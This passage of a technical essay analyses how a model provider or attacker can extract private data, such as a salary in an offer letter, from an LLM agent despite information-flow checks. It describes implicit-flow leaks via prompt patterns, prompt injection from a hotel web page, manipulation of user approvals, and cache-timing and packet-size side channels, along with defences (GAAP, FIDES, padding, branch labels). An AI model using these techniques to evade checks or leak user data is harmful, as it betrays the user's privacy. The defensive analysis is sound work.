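However, AgenTEE doesn't guarantee this. Its threat model covers attempts to steal the companies' assets, but not attempts by a model provider to get the user's data. Each TEE has a network connection to its owner, and Alice can't look inside the TEE to see what it sends. To prevent a leak, her operating system would have to cut the connection to P after the model arrives and before it reads the letter.

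Abdollahi and colleagues found that software protected by AgenTEE ran at most 5.14% slower than the same software running as ordinary processes. But they had to test a prototype on a small, cheap computer, because nobody yet sold hardware with the Arm security features that AgenTEE needs. On that computer, a typical chatbot query to a model with one billion parameters took nearly five minutes, with or without the protection. The researchers expect modern phones to be much faster, but a model good enough to replace P's best one would also be far larger.

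### Sending P only a short answer

Sometimes P's model needs information from the letter to choose the next step. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to draft an acceptance if the salary is above 68,000 euros and a counteroffer if it isn't. A local model can process the letter and return yes or no. TACIT would keep even that answer wrapped, so P's model couldn't use it to choose between the two drafts.

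FIDES has labels that can make an exception for short answers. Costa and colleagues extend each label to a pair (ℓ, μ), where ℓ is the ordinary security label and μ is the type of the data. They order types by how much information a value can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string.

A `bool` is true or false, an `enum` is one item from a fixed list, and a `string` is free text. When the scaffold combines two values, it joins both parts of their labels:

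(ℓ₁, μ₁) ⊔ (ℓ₂, μ₂) = (ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, μ₁ ⊔ μ₂).

The type is reliable because FIDES enforces it while the quarantined model generates its answer. When the planning model calls `query_llm` on hidden data, it specifies a format for the answer. The software that runs the quarantined model then blocks any output that doesn't fit, so an answer labeled `bool` can't contain a paragraph of the letter.

Costa and colleagues' main example concerns integrity. A policy might let a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted web page influence an important action, because an attacker who controls the page can change only that answer. The policy would block free text from the same page, because that text could contain new instructions.

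A confidentiality policy can use the same distinction. The answer about Alice's salary has the label ({Alice, Bob}, bool). The scaffold's usual check would keep the answer from P, but Alice could authorise an exception for values of type `bool`. The exception would declassify the answer, while the letter would keep its label.

We can count how much such an exception releases. If an answer has n possible values, P learns at most log₂ n bits from it on average:

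| Answer | Possible values | Most that P can learn on average |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three categories | 3 | about 1.6 bits |
| A salary in whole thousands from 37,000 to 100,000 | 64 | 6 bits |
| 100 characters of lowercase letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | about 475 bits |

Suppose P considers all 64 salaries equally likely. Learning whether the salary is above 68,000 leaves 32 possibilities either way, so P learns one bit. If the question is whether the salary is exactly 100,000, the answer is usually no, and P learns almost nothing. But if the answer is yes, P learns the exact salary, which is six bits. On average, P learns about 0.12 bits from this second question.

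Both answers have the type `bool`, so the answer to a harmless question gets the same label as the answer to a revealing one. In FIDES, the planning model writes the question, so P's model could choose the most revealing one. Alice should therefore approve the question as well as the type of answer. She also needs to limit how many answers P can get, because joining two `bool` labels gives `bool` again, even though two answers can reveal twice as much.

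A model still has to read the whole letter to produce the short answer, so Alice needs a local or attested model for that step.

### Which method suits the offer letter?

A local model is probably the best choice for Alice's original request, because a one-page letter is easy to summarise and she doesn't have to let anyone else read it. If she wanted detailed advice on a long contract, a small model might miss too much, so an attested service would be more attractive. The table assumes that the scaffold checks every prompt and that an email tool lets the finished summary go to Bob.

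| Method | What P can read | Effect on reader sets | What Alice has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model, as in TACIT | Alice's request and the program its model wrote | The letter stays {Alice, Bob} | The software on her laptop, including the local model | A capable computer, and perhaps a worse summary |
| Placeholders, as in SlotGuard | The letter, except for the details that SlotGuard replaced | The redacted copy becomes {Alice, Bob, P, C} | SlotGuard to find every private detail | Much of the letter still reaches P |
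| Attested hardware at P | Nothing in the letter, if the protection works | The letter becomes {Alice, Bob, E} | The chips, the attested program and physical security at C | Somebody has to review each new version of the program |
| Yes-or-no answer, as in FIDES | One answer about the letter | The answer becomes {Alice, Bob, P, C}; the letter stays {Alice, Bob} | The model that reads the letter, and her own choice of question | P can't write the summary, so another model has to |

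## What can the provider learn when every prompt passes the check?

Suppose Alice's scaffold checks every prompt and never sends P any text from her offer letter. P can still learn about her salary through implicit flows, such as a request for a soup recipe that the agent makes only when the salary is high. The proof for the repaired model call had to assume that there were no implicit flows.

### Seventeen bits in harmless prompts

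Let Alice's salary be a whole number of euros below 131,072, which is 2¹⁷. P's model writes this program, and the scaffold runs it on her laptop:

```
salary = read_salary("offer.txt")
if salary >= 65536:
    ask_model("Suggest a lentil soup.")
ask_model("What should I do next?")
```

Neither prompt contains anything from the letter. The program makes the last call whatever the salary is, so P can tell when the program has skipped the soup request. P receives both prompts if the salary is at least 65,536 and only the last one if it is lower, so in either case P can rule out half of the possible salaries.

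P's model can answer "What should I do next?" with the same program and a new threshold, halfway through the remaining range. If the salary is 90,000, the first four rounds go like this:

| Threshold | Does P get a soup request? | Salaries still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | Yes | 65,536 to 131,071 |
| 98,304 | No | 65,536 to 98,303 |
| 81,920 | Yes | 81,920 to 98,303 |
| 90,112 | No | 81,920 to 90,111 |

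After k rounds, 2¹⁷⁻ᵏ possible salaries remain, so 17 rounds determine the exact figure. By then P has received 26 prompts (17 asking what to do next and nine asking for soup), all of which passed the check.

P could also do this in one round. A program could use 17 if-statements, each adding either "lentil" or "tomato" to a shopping list depending on one binary digit of the salary, and then send the list to P. Under an analysis that tracks only the copying of data, the list counts as public because every word came from the program itself.

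| What depends on the salary | Patterns P can distinguish | Most that P can learn on average |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent makes one call | 2 | 1 bit |
| How often it repeats a call, from 0 to 15 times | 16 | 4 bits |
| The order of nine different questions | 362,880 | about 18.5 bits |
| The wording of a prompt with 17 two-way choices | 131,072 | 17 bits |

### The provider chooses the questions

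A non-malicious program can leak too. Alice might want an acceptance letter if the salary is above 68,000 and a counteroffer otherwise. If the program requests the matching draft from P's model, P learns whether the salary is above 68,000. If she repeats the request next week, P receives the same bit again, so a provider that only observes the prompts would still have just one bit.

A dishonest provider can choose the next threshold after each result, because it both receives the prompts and writes the agent's next action. The shared printer in Myers and Liskov's example can't do this, because it receives pages but doesn't write the program that prints them.

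Even if P is an honest company, an employee who can alter the model and read its traffic could do this, and so could an intruder on P's servers. A stranger who hides instructions in a web page could make the agent ask revealing questions, but would also need to see the resulting calls, for instance by operating one of the tools.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer "limited information" from the agent's decisions. That is fair for an adversary who can only watch, but it understates what one who writes the program can learn. Each leak is at most one bit, but P can ask for as many bits as it needs.

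### Labeling the branch

To prevent this, the system can label the program's control state as well as its data. Once the program has branched on the salary, everything it does inside the branch carries the salary's label. The soup request then has the reader set {Alice, Bob}, so the scaffold does not send it to P.

If the scaffold stops the program after the refusal, P still learns the bit, because P receives nothing when the salary is high and "What should I do next?" when it is low. The noninterference theorem for the LLMbda calculus allows this leak because it does not account for whether programs finish. Each run leaks only one bit this way, but Alice may well restart a program that keeps stopping, and each new run can leak another bit.

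Labels can also leak information. Suppose an employer's software labels offer letters {Alice, Bob} when the salary is at least 65,536 and {Alice, P, C} when it is lower. When the scaffold refuses to send a letter, P can infer that the salary is high. Garby and colleagues met a general form of this problem in their calculus, which lets a program test the label on a piece of data without putting that label on the result. This is convenient for writing policies, but they found that it is incompatible with noninterference unless the tests obey further restrictions, stated in their theorem. In practice, an employer should base labels on facts that P may know, such as the folder a file is in.

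### Does GAAP track branches?

GAAP's April prototype relied on Pyre to track private data. According to Pyre's *Pysa (Static Analysis for Security)*, the analysis follows operations on data. If `x` is private, the analysis also labels `x + 10` and a sentence that includes `x` as private. It doesn't label a constant as private when the program chose that constant by testing `x`.

Developers can configure Pyre to report any private value that appears in a condition. This would catch the program that asks for soup, but also a harmless one that checks Alice's date of birth to see whether she can vote. With Pyre's ordinary settings, GAAP would have treated the soup request as public and let P work out the salary. So unless the developers had added such a rule, the analysis could not support the April guarantee that P learns no private data without permission.

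Pyre also misses some direct copying. Pyre's *Debugging False Positives and False Negatives* lists flows through global variables, which the tool tracks poorly because it analyses parts of a program in parallel, and flows through objects whose types it can't determine. These gaps are tolerable when the tool is used to find accidental bugs in a company's own code, but they are more serious when P writes the code and can read the same documentation. If GAAP let a program pass the salary through a global variable in a way that Pyre misses, P might get the salary directly, without needing 17 questions.

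GAAP's developers have since replaced Pyre. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in the later version of *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, criticise existing Python tools as incomplete and introduce a small planning language of their own. Every instruction is either a tool call or an if-statement that selects the next instruction. The salary program would look roughly like this:

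1. Read the salary.
2. If it is at least 65,536, go to 3. Otherwise, go to 4.
3. Ask the model for a soup recipe.
4. Ask the model what to do next.

GAAP finds the nearest instruction that the program must reach whichever branch it takes (the nearest post-dominator, in compiler terms). Here that is instruction 4. GAAP gives the salary's taint to every instruction between the branch and instruction 4, which is only instruction 3, and then checks whether P may receive the salary.

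If Alice has forbidden it, GAAP blocks the soup request but lets the program continue. The blocked call returns an error that carries the same taint, so the program can't reveal the refusal to P later. P receives only the prompt from instruction 4, whether the salary is high or low, which closes the channel in this example. Stanley and colleagues claim that GAAP resists leaks caused by the presence or absence of tool calls.

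They also tested it against seven attacks, including one called Control-flow, and none succeeded. A judging model and Conseca each let five of the seven through on at least some tasks.

Two gaps seem to remain. GAAP taints every instruction inside a loop, but by the rule above it wouldn't taint a call that comes after the loop. A program could loop forever if the salary is high and otherwise go on to query P, so P would learn one bit from whether the query arrives, a leak known as progress leakage. GAAP could end a loop after a fixed time and continue with the next instruction, but then the query would arrive late instead of never arriving.

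Delays can also reveal information to P. If Alice hasn't yet decided whether P may have her salary, GAAP pauses at instruction 3 to get her decision. It never reaches that instruction if the salary is low. P could therefore infer a high salary from a long wait before the next prompt, even if she refuses. Once GAAP has stored her refusal, later blocked calls won't cause such a wait.

### Is full noninterference too strict?

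Costa and colleagues settled for explicit secrecy in FIDES because they thought full noninterference would be too restrictive. If their reading of noninterference were applied to the provider, an agent that opened Alice's letter could never query P again. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, make the same compromise.

Their argument is right for an agent that chooses one step at a time from everything it has read. Once the model has seen the salary, any later decision might depend on it, and the scaffold can't identify a point where that influence ends. So the agent's run has no equivalent of instruction 4, where the branches meet again.

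But the argument is weaker for an agent that writes its program before reading the secret, because the code shows where each branch ends. It is also weaker when FIDES hides the letter in a variable. The planning model then chooses its next step from a public history, so the letter's contents can't affect that choice.

The version of GAAP that completed its own suite with no permission refused included control taints, which is some evidence that labeling branches is practical. But GAAP's developers granted the permissions it requested, including many to share data with the model. A user who refused all of those would see more of the problem that worries Costa and colleagues.

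### Fixed calls and limited calls

The scaffold can also avoid the problem by deciding on the pattern of calls before anything reads the letter. In the soup example, it would request the recipe in both cases and discard the answer when the program doesn't need it. P would then receive the same two prompts whatever the salary is.

For a longer task, the scaffold might always make five queries to P at one-minute intervals, adding dummy queries, which Alice also pays for, when the task needs fewer than five. The wording and order of the queries must also be independent of the letter, or P could infer the salary from the shopping list. This works well for routine jobs such as summarising a letter with a local model and formatting the result with P's. It doesn't suit open-ended work, where nobody knows in advance how many calls the agent will need.

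A cheaper option is to limit how much P can learn. Suppose the scaffold allows P five observations that each have two possible outcomes. Then P can narrow 131,072 salaries to

131,072 / 2⁵ = 4,096.

P would know Alice's salary to within about 4,000 euros, which is probably accurate enough for its purposes. The same limit protects a random 128-bit access key very well, since 2¹²³ possibilities remain. A limit is much better at protecting keys and passwords than at protecting facts that are useful even when approximate.

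The scaffold would have to count the patterns that P can distinguish, since a limit of one call doesn't help if that call contains 17 word choices. It would also have to keep the count between sessions, or P could ask five questions today and five more tomorrow. GAAP already keeps its disclosure log between tasks, so the log would be a natural place for this total.

Of these defences, labeling the branch is probably best for an agent that plans in code, provided that blocked calls don't stop the program. A fixed pattern is more useful when a local model has to make decisions that nobody can analyse. Limits are useful mainly as a backup for either.

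### Who decides what to release?

Sometimes Alice wants P to learn something. If she lets P know whether her salary is above 68,000, noninterference no longer holds, but she would still object if P used that permission to get 17 answers. Robust declassification is a security property for such cases. *A Calculus for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2021) describes it as a requirement that attackers influence neither the decision to disclose information nor the choice of what to disclose.

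A one-line program in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) violates it:

p := u * s

Here s is secret, the attacker controls u, and everyone can see p. If the attacker sets u to 0, the program outputs 0 and reveals nothing, but if the attacker sets u to 1, it outputs the secret. The property requires that an attacker who interferes learn no more than one who only watches, so this program violates it.

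P's questions about the salary fail for the same reason. P chooses the threshold u and learns whether s ≥ u, and it learns more from some thresholds than from others. If trusted code fixes the threshold at 68,000, P gets the same bit whatever it does.

*The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) applies the idea to a password checker. Each wrong guess reveals a little about the password, so an attacker who can make enough guesses will find it. In the paper's design, if untrusted data affects the guess, the result stays sealed off from the rest of the program, which behaves as if the release had never happened. Alice's scaffold could treat comparisons similarly, releasing the answer if she typed the threshold and keeping it sealed if P's model generated the threshold.

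Robust declassification also covers attackers who control a tool result. Suppose Alice asks her agent to book a hotel, and the hotel's web page contains hidden text that tells the agent to have its model read offer.txt before booking. If the agent sends P the letter in offer.txt because of that text, the page's author has caused the release. This violates the property even if Alice once gave P permission to read the letter.

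GAAP would allow the release in that case. Its permissions limit what P can receive, but they don't determine who may trigger a disclosure within that limit. A FIDES policy does better here by permitting consequential tool calls only when no untrusted data could have influenced them. Costa and colleagues observe that this policy on its own amounts to a form of robust declassification. Any release then happens in a trusted context, so they think it is reasonable to assume someone intended it.

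That assumption depends on trusting the model. If P is a possible attacker, then P has influenced every answer its model writes, including the ones in a context that FIDES would call trusted. With integrity labels written as sets of possible writers, every action that the model chooses has P in its writer set. The strict rule for a release to P would be:

P ∉ writers(the decision to release) ∪ writers(the choice of data).

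Under this rule, only Alice and code that P can't influence may decide to send P restricted data. The planning model could still do most of Alice's work, but it couldn't start the process that sends it her letter. *Nonmalleable Information Flow* (2017) states the general requirement that, in systems with many principals, nobody whom a principal distrusts may influence the declassification of that principal's secrets.

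### Does Alice's approval count?

Suppose P's model requests the letter anyway, the scaffold asks Alice, and she clicks "allow". Under the strict property, her approval isn't enough, because P decided whether to make a request, when to make it, and which file to ask for. A different attack would have led to a different release, or to none.

By clicking, Alice endorses the request, meaning she vouches for it even though it came from an untrusted source. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) points out that enforcing robust declassification requires banning endorsement, because endorsed data may legitimately influence later releases. Its own, weaker definition compares what different attacks reveal only up to the first endorsement. Under that definition, Alice's approval can justify the release, though whether it should do so depends on what she thought she was approving.

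The scaffold should therefore write the question itself, using details from the labels, as GAAP does. P's model might instead write "May I check your file to avoid a mistake?" GAAP's question names the data and the recipient, such as a particular file and the email address that would receive it. If a program has copied the letter into a file called notes.txt, GAAP's disclosure log also links the new file to the original, so the harmless filename doesn't hide its contents.

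But Alice can still make a bad decision when GAAP's question is truthful. A GAAP plan can print messages to the user, so a compromised agent could claim that it urgently needs the letter just before GAAP asks for permission. It could also wait until Alice is working on her job offer and expects such a request. Costa and colleagues warn that relying on people to confirm actions leads to confirmation fatigue and social engineering.

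An approval may also cover more than Alice expects. Each GAAP permission covers a whole item for an outside party. If she allows P to have her salary so that it can be compared with 68,000, GAAP stores the permission, and P can ask the other questions without another prompt. GAAP is right to treat a comparison as a disclosure of the salary, because repeated comparisons quickly narrow it down, but Alice may not see it that way. Similarly, GAAP identifies a file by its path, so permission to share a calendar file today seems to cover whatever she adds to it next month. She can avoid this by allowing the disclosure "just once".

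A better dialog would show Alice the exact text that P will receive. For a yes-or-no answer, it would show the condition, such as "P will learn whether your salary is above 68,000 euros." If the scaffold releases only what she approves, a compromised agent can still choose when to ask, but it can't swap in another question after she approves.

Refusals are more robust than approvals. If Alice decides before a task that P must never read offer.txt, no later request can change the result, as long as the scaffold doesn't keep asking her. She should decide about her most sensitive files in advance, when nobody is trying to influence the decision.

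### What other people can observe

Outsiders can also learn something from the model calls, even if they never see a prompt in plain text. Costa and colleagues don't model timing or the length of network packets, and GAAP's guarantee doesn't cover metadata either.

The prompt cache is one source of timing leaks. A provider answers faster when it has already processed the beginning of a prompt. If customers shared a cache, one of them could guess the beginning of another's prompt, send it, and measure how long the first word of the answer took. A quick response would suggest that someone had recently sent the same text.

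To find Alice's salary this way, an attacker would need to guess everything in her prompt up to the salary, then try one figure at a time. With 64 plausible salaries, that takes at most 64 guesses. Each guess may enter the cache, so the attacker can measure it cleanly only once before the entry expires. An agent's prompt is also harder to guess than a form letter, because it often begins with personal details such as a directory path.

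A provider can stop strangers from doing this by giving each customer a separate cache. Colleagues on the same company account might still share one, which matters if Alice hasn't told them about her new job. In terms of labels, the response time is an output that depends on earlier prompts, so anyone who can measure it learns something about the data in those prompts. Similar timing leaks turn up even in careful designs, including Google's Private AI Compute.

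Somebody on the network between Alice and P can also see when encrypted data moves and roughly how much, though not the words themselves. Many services stream an answer a few characters at a time. If each piece travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the approximate lengths of the words, and an observer can compare the sequence with those of known answers to guess the topic. Even without streaming, the length of an answer can reveal something about it, since "yes" is longer than "no".

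Each prompt an agent sends contains the previous one plus whatever is new, so the increase in size from one request to the next also shows roughly how long the new message is. An observer who knows the sizes of a few documents might recognise which one the agent has just read.

The provider can pad every piece of an answer to the same length, or send several words at a time at regular intervals. The scaffold can pad its requests and turn streaming off, since a program that waits for a complete tool call gains little from receiving part of it early. Padding uses more bandwidth and batching adds delay, and neither hides the number of calls unless the scaffold also follows a fixed schedule.

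This affects Alice even if she sends her letter to attested hardware. The label {Alice, Bob, E} allows the program E to read the text but excludes P and C. Because P and C run the network around E, they can still see when her prompts arrive, how large they are and how long the answers take. The scaffold therefore has to treat P and C as readers of the traffic pattern, even when it has good reason not to list them as readers of the letter.
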